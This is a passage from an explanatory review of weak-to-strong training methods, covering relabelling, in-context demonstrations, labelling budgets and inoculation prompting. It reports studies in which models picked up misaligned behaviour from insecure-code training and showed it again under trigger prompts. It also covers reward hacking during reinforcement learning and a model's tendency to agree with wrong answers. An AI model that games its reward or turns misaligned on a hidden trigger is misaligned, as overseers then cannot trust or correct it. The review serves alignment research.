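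The proof assumes that the weak answers don't resemble answers to any other task the strong model knows. In an extension of the theory, the researchers exclude the case where there is such a resemblance, calling it "obviously problematic for concept inference". An overseer who shares popular misconceptions creates this case, because the model already knows how to answer as most people would.

Something similar happened in an experiment that used short biographies of 52 famous women, into which researchers had inserted factual errors. They wanted a model to learn to write about women more often without learning the errors. When the model inferred the pattern from several biographies, it picked up harmful attitudes because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements.

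The researchers instead showed the model one biography at a time and asked it to improve the text. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy score was 8.76 before training, 6.81 after training on the false biographies, and 8.77 after training on the improved ones. Some errors remained in the improved biographies. One false biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist whose work helped save the crew of a ship called *Arctic Explorer 13*. The improved version corrected her profession but kept the false claim about the ship.

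### Are the remaining errors ones the model shares?

Suppose the overseer mislabels 30 of the hundred statements, and relabelling corrects 20 of those errors but introduces 5 new ones. That leaves 15 errors, so label accuracy rises from 70 to 85 percent.

The model now makes all 15 errors itself, at least when the demonstrations are in its prompt. In 10 cases it gave the same wrong answer as the overseer, and in 5 it introduced a new error. Fitting these errors takes very little training. Wrong labels take time to overturn a correct answer the model is confident in, but here the model already favors the wrong answer, so it needs no training steps to adopt it, and training only makes it more confident.

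How much this matters depends on why the model agreed. Training on a wrong answer does little new damage if the model would have given that answer without any demonstrations. But if the demonstrations misled the model, training makes their influence last after they are removed. An overseer could look for such cases by asking each question with and without demonstrations, although a changed answer might also mean that the demonstrations corrected a mistake.

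These errors are also hard to find by checking disagreements. Relabelling changes 25 labels, correcting 20 and making 5 wrong. An expert who checked all 25 would find those 5 errors but miss the other 10, which are among the 75 labels on which the model and overseer agree.

The result also depends on the kind of error. In version A, where the 30 errors are scattered, a model that knows the answers should correct nearly all of them. In version B, the errors fall on the misconceptions, and two misconceptions in the prompt may be enough to make the model repeat every one, in which case relabelling would correct none of the errors.

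Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of inherited errors. For the main kind of student they analyse, which fits its labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows,

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent}$$

where *A* is the student's error with correct labels. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor is better for a student, so someone may need a few correct labels to find out. The theory covers linear classifiers on frozen hidden states, but excludes full fine-tuning.

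One refinement is to relabel only the questions that the strong model seems able to answer correctly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a model to predict which questions these are, uses the strong model's own labels for them, and smooths the weak labels for the rest. Wrong answers that the strong model gives with high confidence could still be used as labels.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove within a similar theory that relabelling and direct training both leave errors that more data can't remove. In a small persona experiment, relabelling kept accuracy but taught the style incompletely. They got better results by sorting the strong model's own answers into clusters and training on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. This requires the strong model to already give the desired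 kind of answer some of the time, and they consider the general procedure impractical for tasks such as maths.

Relabelling can remove errors that the model recognises once it knows the task. Internal coherence maximization goes further and does not use the overseer's labels. The errors that relabelling removes are the ones the model disbelieves, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues linked to misalignment. Relabelling keeps the errors the model believes and any that the prompt leads it to copy.

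### Training with demonstrations in the prompt

The prompt can also stay in place during training, so that each example begins with a few demonstrations. Mallen and Belrose tested this in a study of how to spend a labelling budget. They assumed that a reliable label costs $1 and a weak one usually costs 10 cents. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from a small Qwen model and then on reliable ones.

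They found three regimes, depending on the budget. With up to about $64, the best plan was to buy only weak labels, because the money would have bought too few reliable ones to train the model well. At $256 to $512, a mixture did best. The first weak labels move the model in roughly the right direction, but later ones add little, so the remaining money is better spent on reliable labels. From about $1,024, it was best to buy only reliable labels. The middle regime was less pronounced when the weak labels were more accurate.

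The table gives average accuracy on three two-label tasks, with the best mixture of labels at each budget.

| | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning with two demonstrations in the prompt | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Prompting alone | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Share of labels that were weak, for both kinds of fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

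If someone spent $257 on a set of labels that was 90 percent weak, they would get about 1,200 weak labels and 135 reliable ones, and each group would cost about half the money. With a budget of $1,025, weak labels would still make up 30 percent of the set but would account for only about 4 percent of the cost.

Adding two demonstrations raised accuracy by 5 points at $65 and by 0 to 3 points at the other budgets. The standard deviations over three runs were 1 to 7 points, so the 5-point gain is a best case. Replacing the weak labels on both demonstrations with reliable ones made little difference, but the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal. Mallen and Belrose suggest that the demonstrations make the task more salient to the model, so it relies less on the training labels to identify the task.

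*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* found larger gains from combining the two, but it tested only correct labels. On 23 difficult tasks, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 68.7 percent after training on 30 examples with demonstrations in the prompt, nearly 12 points more than with prompting alone and 16 more than with fine-tuning alone. With about 150 examples, it scored 78.7 percent, 9 points above fine-tuning alone.

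Demonstrations reduce the number of labels a model needs to work out the task, but they don't make the targets it trains on any more accurate. Buying reliable labels fixes that only if somebody can produce them. Another risk, so far untested, is that if the demonstrations contain the same systematic mistakes as the targets, the model could learn to infer the mistakes from the demonstrations, much as students in an earlier experiment learned to repeat a supervisor's opinion when it appeared in the question. Keeping the demonstrations in the prompt after training would then keep the mistakes there too.

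### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, the prompt asks for the flawed behaviour or describes it during training, and the user leaves that instruction out afterwards. The aim is for the model to learn to make the mistake only when the prompt calls for it, so that it might stop once the prompt changes.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English once that instruction was removed, though still often in capitals.

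They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which weakens the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Suppose a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.1, but 0.8 when instructed to say what most people believe. If the overseer's label is the misconception, the loss is 2.30 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. The push on the model's log-odds is proportional to one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

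A follow-up test supports this explanation. The researchers first trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when its instructions named it Alice and in Spanish when they named it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same method for imperfect oversight. In the test closest to a systematic labelling error, Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one. The scores were genuine, but the selection was misleading, and the test reviews had the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher sentiment recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead did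 much worse.

In another test, Qwen 2 7B trained only on programs written to pass one visible test case and fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. One of the best prompts contained an example of such a program instead of an instruction, so a bad example in the training prompt can protect a model from bad training data.

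For the overseer in version B, the training prompt could include the instruction "Answer as most people would". The overseer wouldn't need to know which statements were wrong, only that the errors followed popular belief. The model would still learn the task from the 70 ordinary statements, and Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they applied inoculation to data without the flaw. None of these studies tried it on an overseer's misconceptions. Scattered errors have no pattern that an instruction could describe.

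The method's main limitation is that it requires knowing the flaw in advance. Its effectiveness also depends on the prompt's wording. When a model was trained on examples where the user was always right, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its later tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

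### Prompts that bring the problem back

After inoculation, other prompts can still bring out the flawed behaviour. Tan and colleagues noticed that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still produce broadly harmful answers from an inoculated model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a harmless prompt can do this too. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Later telling the model that it was a truth-seeking AI brought out misaligned answers, though the same instruction had no such effect on the original model.

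Prompts with the opposite meaning could also trigger the unwanted behavior. Some models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" took on the unwanted persona from their training data even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. With the original instruction, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31 percent of the time for models trained without inoculation.

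Their experiment with wrong trivia answers most closely resembles training on an overseer's mistakes. The training prompt was an instruction to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful responses to everything else. After GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself under that prompt, it gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions about 12 percent of the time when the prompt was used again. The figure was about 22 percent when it had trained on another model's answers instead. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under benign or opposite prompts.

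Relabelled data also consists of the model's own answers, so combining relabelling with inoculation might reduce the problem. But using a model's own answers did not help Qwen3-32B as it did GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. An overseer trying to elicit knowledge would also want to know whether the models went back to answering trivia correctly, but the experiment measured misaligned responses instead.

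So inoculation reduces how far a known flaw spreads to ordinary prompts, but leaves it in place on prompts that resemble the training context. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), other work from 2026 found only partial protection against reward hacking (gaming the scoring) during reinforcement learning. Another study attributed part of inoculation's effect to using any fixed prompt in training. That may be right, but Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well.

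*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) narrows the set of triggers by adding clean examples under many other prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and instructions to do the opposite. An overseer who can't judge hard questions could take clean examples from easy ones, but an innocent prompt might still bring back the mistakes on hard ones.
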